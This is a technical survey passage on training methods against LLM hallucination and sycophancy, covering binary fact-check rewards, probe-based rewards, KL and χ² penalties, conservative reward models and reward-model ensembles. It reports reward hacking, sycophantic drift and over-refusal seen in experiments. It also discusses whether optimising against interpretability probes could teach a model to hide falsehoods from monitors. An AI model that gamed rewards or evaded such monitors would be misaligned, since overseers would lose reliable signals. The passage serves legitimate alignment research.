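In terms of the thresholds for short questions, a reward of 1 for abstaining and 0 for an error sets the threshold for answering at 100% confidence. Real models fall between the two columns. Qwen3 8B still answered nearly half of the PopQA questions and lost few correct answers, so it must have had some ability to recognise questions it was likely to get wrong. Training also stopped after about 2,000 steps, well before the model could have reached the optimum in either column.

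### Pressure towards short answers

Binary RAR also favours short answers much more strongly than a reward for precision, the share of claims that are true. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time and one with thirty claims 21% of the time, but average precision is 95% for both. If the reference model wrote answers of the two lengths equally often, the filtered model would write the short one 74% of the time. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that filtering preserves the proportions among error-free answers but not the typical length of an answer.

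In the KL ablation by Chen and colleagues, the model trained with β at 0.001 wrote brief, uninformative answers that received high rewards, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.001 for Qwen3 8B and 0.003 for Qwen3 4B, so the failure probably occurred in the smaller model. A threefold difference in β can evidently determine whether the method works, and the right value seems to depend on the model.

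Dymetman gives one reason a small β can be harmful in practice. A network that shares its parameters across all its answers can usually only approximate the filtered model. In a toy example with five possible answers, three of them valid, one candidate policy gives a valid answer 93% of the time and keeps almost the same mix of valid answers as the filtered model. Another is valid 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. With a small enough β, the repetitive policy scores better under the objective because its extra validity outweighs the lost variety. Dymetman studies reasoning with verifiable rewards, but a model that keeps to short, safe statements about every topic would similarly gain validity and lose variety.

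In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an all-or-nothing reward with no KL penalty. An answer earned the reward only if a reference document supported every claim, and it lost up to 0.2 if it contained little information. On LongFact, a set of questions that ask for detailed answers, Qwen3 4B's claims fell from 22.6 per answer to 11.2, while the share that were correct rose from 90% to 96%. Each answer therefore had about two fewer false claims and nine or ten fewer correct ones. The model also declined about 30% of requests for biographies. When the reward also covered a summary of the model's reasoning, answers kept more detail, with 14.7 claims each on LongFact.

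They tried two other ways to restore the detail. One was to reward answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but this barely increased the number of claims. The other was to reward the number of claims, which did increase it but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. Meta's relevance term, however, was accompanied by more detail and higher accuracy, so the outcome must also depend on the rest of the training method.

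It is also unclear how much of Binary RAR's success comes from the reward being binary. Wang and colleagues found little difference between an all-or-nothing reward and one based on the share of supported claims. Chen and colleagues found that AlpacaEval scores still fell when they turned VeriScore into a binary reward with a cut-off at 0.5. Scores also fell when they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, and when they had the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. Their best results required a binary verdict on the whole answer, a search for contradictions, and a KL penalty strong enough to prevent very short answers.

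### Claims that the fact-checker cannot settle

Fact-checkers often find no evidence either way. In Song and colleagues' human check of VeriScore, search results were inconclusive for about two in five claims. A reward for claims that the evidence supports treats these claims as false, while a reward for claims that the evidence doesn't contradict treats them as true.

Requiring support for every claim discourages true statements about poorly documented subjects, while looking only for contradictions could teach a model to prefer made-up claims that are hard to check. There is no sign that the second problem occurred on a large scale with Binary RAR, since the hallucination rate fell by 24 points in a test that counted claims as false unless documents supported them. Longer training could make it more of a problem.

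The verifier can also misjudge claims that the documents do confirm or refute. In the earlier example, the model is right 80% of the time. If the verifier always accepts a fifth of its wrong answers, perhaps because they contain a common misconception, those answers earn full reward. Even in the ideal case, the policy is then wrong 3% of the time, and changing β cannot remove the errors. False alarms add to the pressure for brevity. If the verifier rejects 1% of true claims, a flawless answer with ten claims loses its reward about 10% of the time, and one with thirty claims loses it 26% of the time. In preliminary experiments by Wang and colleagues, Gemini Flash gave worse results as the verifier than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model that judged more strictly.

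Checking every answer during training is slow and takes a lot of hardware. The original VeriScore software takes about two minutes per answer, and *Learning to Reason for Factuality* cut this to under five seconds by running the searches and checks in parallel. Verification still needed 32 H100 GPUs, as many as the training itself. Binary RAR checks the whole answer in one pass and is two to four times as fast as VeriScore on the same kind of hardware. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts before training and adds a general quality reward and a length penalty.

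Chen and colleagues also collected their documents in advance, by searching for the text of a reference answer to each prompt. This saves work, but if a model approaches the question differently from the reference answer, it may make claims that the stored pages don't address. If the pages are irrelevant, every answer in the group gets a reward of 1, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

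They discarded any prompt for which the search returned fewer than three documents. This makes the reward more reliable, but it removes obscure subjects from training, and models tend to know least about those. Some of the improvement still carried over to obscure subjects, since WildHallucinations includes many rare entities. There may be no document to check against for unpublished work, very recent events or local matters, so a developer would learn more from a test that reports errors on these topics separately. On contested subjects, the search may return documents that disagree or share the same mistake.

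### Rewarding signals from the model's own activations

One way to reduce the searching is to run it once, on a large sample of claims, and train a small network to predict the verdicts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, did this with probes on the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B. They call the method RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards). Others had already used a probe to penalise sycophancy, but Prasad's team built their reward around correcting mistakes.

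Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracted about five million claims from Gemma's answers and checked them with web search. It found support for 65% and marked 23% as unsupported. One probe was then trained to locate claims in a text and another to predict which were hallucinated. Given one hallucinated and one supported claim, the second probe ranks them correctly about 94% of the time.

When that probe flags a claim, the model has to decide whether to keep it, retract it or correct it. In one example, the model wrote that Babe Ruth had won 12 World Series, then added that the true number was seven. Before training, Gemma tried to correct 48% of its unsupported claims, but only 15% of those corrections fixed the error. Its retractions were better, with 69% withdrawing the right claim.

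The researchers trained two more probes to predict how Gemini would judge corrections and retractions, and used the probes' scores as the reward. They multiplied each score by the results of two checks from a language model to keep the text readable and specific. The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new model's text. Computing rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The saving applies only to scoring during training, and a developer must still pay for the labels used to train the probes.

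The resulting system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. Most of that reduction depends on leaving the probes switched on after training.

| What happened to the original hallucinations | Share |
|---|---|
| The trained model avoided them without help | 10% |
| Corrections inserted in the text made later claims more accurate | 35% |
| Corrections and retractions dealt with the flagged claims themselves | 13% |
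| Remained | 42% |

To reach 58%, the model also drafts 32 versions of each correction and uses the reward probes to choose one. If the corrections are not inserted into the answer as the model writes it, the reduction is 31%. Gemma without reinforcement learning, but with the probes and inserted corrections, achieves about the same reduction, which is a little over half of the full 58%. A developer who deployed the trained model alone would get only the 10% reduction.

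The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. About one in seven flags was on a claim that was not a hallucination, which could lead the model to retract something true.

Training had little measured effect on general skills. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by no more than a point, and MMLU fell by two. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), or 59.1 with inserted corrections. Gemini rated the trained model's answers better than the original's in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons. These comparisons left out the inserted corrections, so they do not show how readers would react to text that repeatedly retracts what it has just stated. Repeated corrections also occasionally made the text break down.

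Gemini also provided the labels and the final scores, although Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand. The probes are trained to match Gemini's verdicts, so they learn its mistakes too. They can score a claim that no document covers, but only by extrapolating from claims that Gemini could check.

### Whether the probes can still serve as monitors

Developers also use probes to monitor deployed models for faults that their text does not reveal. *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, an online discussion, raises the objection that optimising against an interpretability method eventually makes the method less reliable. A model that loses reward whenever a probe detects a falsehood might stop stating falsehoods, or it might learn to represent them in a way the probe cannot detect. One commenter partly disagrees and thinks some kinds of AI could become safer if interpretability tools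 fed into their rewards.

In its post *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire replies that having the probes read a frozen copy of the original model removes the incentive to hide from them. Training cannot send gradients through the probes, and changing the new model's activations does not increase its reward, which depends only on the text. The reward probes were also about as good at choosing corrections when they read the trained model's activations as when they read the original's. Goodfire fairly calls this "only a first data point", since the comparison comes from one run of about 360 steps.

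The probes that detect hallucinations never supplied a reward, so their continued usefulness is little evidence of how a probe would fare under direct optimisation. The frozen copy also does not prevent ordinary reward hacking. As with any learned reward, the model can still find wording that the reward probes overrate, and longer training gives it more opportunities. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might defeat their safeguards.

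Another objection would apply even if the probes stayed accurate. A critic replying to *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that interpretability tools need to remain a "held-out test set for alignment". Once a developer has trained on a signal, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence that the model behaves well. The post defends research on the question but does not predict that the methods will benefit frontier models. It describes them as a longer-term bet because they are hard to fit into current training systems.

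Losing a probe as a monitor may be acceptable for hallucination, since developers can still check a sample of claims against documents. For deception, there may be no outside source to check, so a working probe could be more useful as a monitor than as a reward. Developers who try RLFR could keep a separate set of probes out of training and regularly compare their results with web searches. If the probes began to miss errors that the searches found, training would have made them less reliable as monitors.

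## KL penalties and conservative reward models

Fact-checkers, probes and penalties for agreement are meant to make the reward more accurate. A developer can also accept that the reward contains errors and train more cautiously. One way is to limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, usually with a KL penalty. Another is to make the reward conservative by giving low rewards to answers that the reward model can't score reliably. Most tests of these methods measure general quality, and very few measure hallucination or sycophancy.

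### What β can and cannot change

Suppose a user is wrong about a fact and the model can either agree or correct them. As in the earlier example of combined rewards, a reward gap of *G* in favor of agreeing multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(*G*/β). Because β is positive, agreement rises when *G* is positive and falls when *G* is negative, and changing β affects only the size of the change. The table shows the rate of agreement for a reference model that agrees 30% of the time.

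| β | Reward favours agreement by 0.2 | Reward favours correction by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 1% |

Raising β from 0.2 to 1 prevents about 20 points of extra sycophancy if the reward is wrong, but gives up about 12 points of improvement if the reward is right.

With more than two answers, β can also affect whether optimisation raises or lowers agreement. In the earlier example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, where one agreeing answer in ten was unusually persuasive, agreement fell slightly under mild optimisation but rose sharply under strong optimisation, so a moderate β works best for limiting agreement.

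### Overoptimisation curves

In overoptimisation, true quality rises at first, then falls while the measured reward keeps rising. This is hard to study with human labellers because measuring true quality throughout training takes a great many labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

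Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The gold score, measured from its starting value, followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and the method. The first curve peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back at zero at twice that distance, so a policy with four times the best KL divergence has lost its entire gain. The RL curve falls more slowly and reaches zero at about 7.4 times the best KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

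Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from the training but reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues also tried several sizes of KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. If it holds more widely, a developer still needs a measure of quality independent of the reward to find where the gold score peaks.

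The gold model can't provide that measure for sycophancy because it learned from human comparisons. If those comparisons favoured agreement, a more sycophantic policy would get a higher gold score, and the curve would show an improvement.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it also overoptimises. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL curve also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length changed the win rate at a given KL divergence but did not prevent the decline at higher divergences, and may have made it worse. Theorists are still working on how to set a KL limit in advance, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how large that limit should be for a given number of comparisons.

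### Large errors at a small KL cost

A KL penalty works only if high rewards require a large change in the policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this condition can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows.

Suppose a policy copies the reference model, except that it raises the probability of answers scoring above some level *t* to 1/*t*. This increases the average reward by about one point or more, whatever the value of *t*. The KL divergence depends on how often the reference model gave such answers. The table compares a heavy tail, where their probability under the reference model was 1/*t*², with a light tail, where it was e^(−*t*).

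| Level *t* | Share of answers above it after training | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the extra reward with almost no increase in KL divergence by producing an answer with an extremely high score once in a thousand times. If those scores are errors, the other 999 answers are no better than before, and limiting the KL divergence cannot rule this out. With the light tail, the same increase in reward always requires a substantial change to the policy.

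Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises true quality without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, the larger reward model's scores had an approximately normal distribution, which is light-tailed. On random text, the smaller model's scores were also approximately normal, but the results for the larger model were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for overrated text and found little that a policy could exploit. Using the best example 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. They conclude that errors in present reward models are probably light-tailed, but that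 those in future ones may not be.

A developer can exclude heavy tails by capping the reward, and rewards of 0 or 1 are already capped. Capping does little to reduce sycophancy, where the typical error is a small, consistent preference for agreement. The encouraging theorem doesn't apply to this error either, because the error is directly related to whether the answer is true, and the quality of a factual answer, such as one naming the capital of Australia, has an upper limit. Kwa and colleagues think that errors in practice probably aren't independent of quality.

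### Penalising poorly covered answers with χ²

A reward model learns from pairs of answers that mostly come from the reference model. If the reference model almost never gives a certain answer, few or no labels cover it, so the reward model's score for it is close to a guess. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to discourage such answers.

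The χ² (chi-squared) divergence can replace the KL penalty. It in effect penalises the average of π/π_ref over the policy's answers, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. When a policy makes an answer 100 times as likely, the ratio is 100 but its logarithm is only 4.6. If rewards range from 0 to *R*, the ideal policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by up to about exp(*R*/β), but under the χ² penalty by only about 1 + *R*/β. If *R* = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

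Huang and colleagues also prove that if the reward model's typical error on the reference model's answers is ε, its average error on a new policy's answers is at most about ε√(1 + χ²), where χ² is the new policy's χ² divergence from the reference model. A χ² penalty is therefore largest where the reward is least reliable. KL divergence does not bound the error this way.

Changing one line of DPO applies the idea to preference pairs. If *z* = π/π_ref, DPO's implied reward is β log *z*, while the modified version's is β(*z* + log *z*), which combines the two penalties.

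One of their examples, with the details adapted here to hallucination, shows the difference. A reference model asked for a biography gives one of four answers:

- a short, accurate one (50% of the time), worth 0.5
- a detailed, accurate one (5%), worth 1
- a detailed, invented one (5%), worth 0
- a useless one (40%), worth 0

The preference data happen to include neither of the detailed answers, and the reward model scores them the wrong way round.

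| Penalty | β | Short, accurate | Detailed, invented | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | – | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| KL | 0.5 | 62% | 17% | 0.33 |
| χ² and KL | 0.5 | 59% | 9% | 0.33 |
| KL | 0.1 | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χ² and KL | 0.1 | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

The two penalties do about equally well when β is large. When β is small, the model trained with the KL penalty almost always invents a biography, while the model trained with the other penalty mostly gives the short, accurate one. Huang and colleagues prove that in a more elaborate version of this example, DPO fails for every value of β, and adding an SFT term to its loss doesn't fix this.

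They tested the change on summaries of Reddit posts, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4o.

| Passes through the data | DPO, β = 0.05 | With χ², β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.005 | With χ², β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the usual settings, a β of 0.05 and one training pass, the difference is within the margin of error. But a badly chosen β or too much training does far less harm. This matters in practice because, in Chen and colleagues' work on Binary RAR, a threefold change in β made the difference between informative answers and uninformatively short ones.

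The experiment did not measure hallucination or sycophancy. The χ² penalty could plausibly reduce invention like that in the example, where the labels are missing. It is less promising against sycophancy. In Huang's theory, the true reward is whatever labellers prefer, so a model that has learned their preference for agreement has made no error. Agreeing answers are also common in most reference models, so the penalty would barely discourage them.

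### Reward models that give unfamiliar facts low scores

Both penalties depend on how far the policy has moved, not on whether an answer is true. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to make the reward model cautious about unfamiliar facts.

One hypothesis is that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches any model only which answers are common in such examples, because it knows nothing that connects the questions to their answers. The model would then give those common answers whenever it is asked an unfamiliar question.

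Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B. In one experiment, they trained the model on multiple-choice questions where the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions shifted towards an even split between B and C, although it still favoured the correct option on familiar ones. In a second experiment, they changed the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions to "I don't know", and the model learned to say this mainly when a question was unfamiliar. When they gave the same number of "I don't know" labels to random questions instead, the model abstained as often on questions it could answer as on those it couldn't.

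Reward models trained to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones behaved the same way. If every unfamiliar example in the training data was correct, the model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. If every unfamiliar example was wrong, it gave unfamiliar answers low scores.

This can easily go wrong when a stronger model writes the training examples. Its answers contain facts that the reward model has never learned, and they get high scores, so the reward model learns to associate unfamiliar claims with high scores.

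A reward model does more harm by scoring claims too high than by scoring them too low. Kang's team gave 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one, so including a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. A claim with a 30% chance of being true is worth −1.5 points on average. If the reward model estimates that chance at 80%, the claim appears to be worth +1, and training makes such claims more common. Scoring claims too low leads the model to omit true facts but does not encourage it to make up false ones.

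The remedy is to train the reward model on answers written by a model with the same knowledge. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for the task, sampled answers from it and scored them with FActScore. They then trained another copy of Llama 2 7B to predict those scores. Subjects unfamiliar to the first copy were also unfamiliar to the second, and the first copy's answers about them were mostly made up. Those answers therefore mostly received low scores, and the reward model learned to predict low scores for unfamiliar subjects. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts.

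They used each reward model in online RL to train Llama 2 7B to write biographies and summaries of film and book plots. The table gives the share of claims that were false.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53% | 55% |
| SFT, then RL with the standard reward model | 47% | 46% |
| SFT, then RL with the conservative reward model | 36% | 20% |

The conservative reward model did not achieve this by suppressing correct facts. At every level of familiarity, the model trained with it gave at least as many correct facts as the SFT model and about as many as the model trained by RL with the standard reward model.

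The answers became less specific on unfamiliar subjects. Asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model placed it in a fictional town in Maine and gave names for the two sisters and the actors who played them. The conservatively trained model said only that it was about two elderly sisters living together in Maine. For the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog, while the conservatively trained model described a series of short films featuring puppets. That description is vaguer but much closer to the truth, though the show was a television programme. The study counted correct facts but has no ratings of usefulness, so it doesn't show whether readers would miss the detail.

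It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from pessimism. The conservative reward model was trained on answers much like those it would later score, while the standard one was trained on a different model's answers, so the conservative one may simply have been more accurate. On the SFT model's answers about unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true scores and the conservative one did not. Under either explanation, the training answers should come from a model with the same knowledge as the one being fine-tuned, which is also the lesson from factuality pairs.

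The method takes less computation than checking every answer during RL, because FActScore only has to label the reward model's training set. But FActScore also measured the final results, so its mistakes could affect both the training labels and the evaluation. The experiments cover two narrow tasks and a model from 2023.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

Disagreement between reward models is another sign that a reward may be wrong. In an ensemble, the developer trains a few copies of a reward model that differ only in their random starting points and combines their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance. The invented scores below show how these differ.

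| Answer | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.3 from all five | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Invention that fools one model | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.88 |
| Flattery that all five favour | 1.6 from all five | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The invented answer scores higher than the sound one under the average, but not under the two cautious rules. The flattering answer scores higher than the sound one under all three, because the five reward models give it similar scores.

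Coste and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters, and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-N selection from up to 12,500 answers, the cautious ensemble rules showed no overoptimisation. With RL, they needed a KL penalty to prevent it, but a coefficient of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. With an ensemble, a developer can therefore use a smaller β and keep more of the benefit of training.

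The wrong labels in that experiment were random, which favors an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and found more errors that the reward models shared. They pretrained a T5 model five times from different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and model size. Models from the same pretraining run tended to make the same mistakes, so ensembles worked better when their members came from different runs. In best-of-N selection of summaries, the chosen summary beat the SFT model's 90% of the time with such an ensemble, 87.3% with an ensemble from a single pretraining run, and 85.3% with a single reward model.

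Even the better ensembles did not stop several kinds of reward hacking. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected helpfulness answers in the preference data were lists, but after training, about half of the model's answers were lists. Models trained for general summary quality wrote summaries twice as long as before. Models trained to keep summaries factually consistent with their source wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, and for this task an ensemble was little better than a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that all the reward models shared the same weakness, a preference for short summaries.

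They explain that an ensemble's members tend to disagree about borderline answers, but can all be confidently wrong about answers unlike anything in their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the policy approaches the one that the average reward would produce. Any bias the reward models share remains in the average.

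Every reward model trained on labellers' choices will tend to learn their preference for agreement, so an ensemble of these models is unlikely to correct it. An ensemble should be more useful against fabrications that only some of its members score too highly. But adding members will not help if they all score a confident fabrication above an answer that openly leaves the information out.

### Direct tests on sycophancy and hallucination

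Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison on sycophancy in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, used it to train three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. The table shows averages over the three models. PPO is an older online RL algorithm than GRPO.

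| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Win rate against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.6% | 44.1 | – |
| PPO | 68.5% | 78.9 | 62.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 54.6% | 69.7 | 62.7% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 50.6% | 66.2 | 63.2% |
| Auditor-gated reward | 36.9% | 78.6 | 71.2% |

The KL penalty lowered sycophancy by 14 points and helpfulness by 9. It undid about 41% of PPO's increase in sycophancy but about 26% of its gain in helpfulness. This fits Gao's comparison with early stopping, because in these runs the reward and true performance rose together for a long time before they diverged. The model was still far more sycophantic than before RL. The ensemble reduced both sycophancy and helpfulness slightly more than the KL penalty did. The table has only one result for each method, so it does not show which would be less sycophantic at equal helpfulness.

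The auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability *A* that a high-scoring answer is genuinely good. Beigi and colleagues train it against a "hacker", a language model rewarded for high-scoring answers that the auditor fails to flag. They then freeze the auditor and train the final policy on the ordinary reward multiplied by *A*². The auditor's estimates average 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploitative ones. At those averages, a genuine answer keeps about 79% of its reward and an exploitative one about 4%.

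This resembles the targeted penalty for agreement more than a KL limit, because it lowers the reward of suspect answers and leaves the others mostly alone. It also transferred between faults, as an auditor trained only on padded summaries lowered Llama 2's sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. At the extreme, there was still a trade-off with helpfulness. When the researchers trained the hacker with more weight on evading the auditor, Llama 3.1's sycophancy fell by another 1.5 points, but its helpfulness fell by 4.7.

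The auditor had an advantage over the other methods, however, because Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of good answers against task-specific measures of correctness, which a KL penalty or an ensemble does not use. The gated runs also kept a KL penalty. The researchers warn that the auditor may miss faults that come from the preference data, because it learns partly from the direction that separates preferred from rejected answers. If labellers reliably chose flattery, the auditor could treat it as genuine.

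There is even less evidence on penalties for hallucination. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that when RL rewarded an answer containing a false claim, the model came to favour that claim in later multiple-choice questions, and the probability that it chose "None of the above" fell by an average of 7.23%. Falsehoods learned early in training persisted to the end. Adding a KL penalty to GRPO reduced this memorisation by only 0.52 points on average.

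A small effect is expected, because one false claim is a tiny part of everything a model can write, and the policy can learn it without moving far from the reference model. The KL penalty also did not stop models from refusing every question in the abstention experiments.
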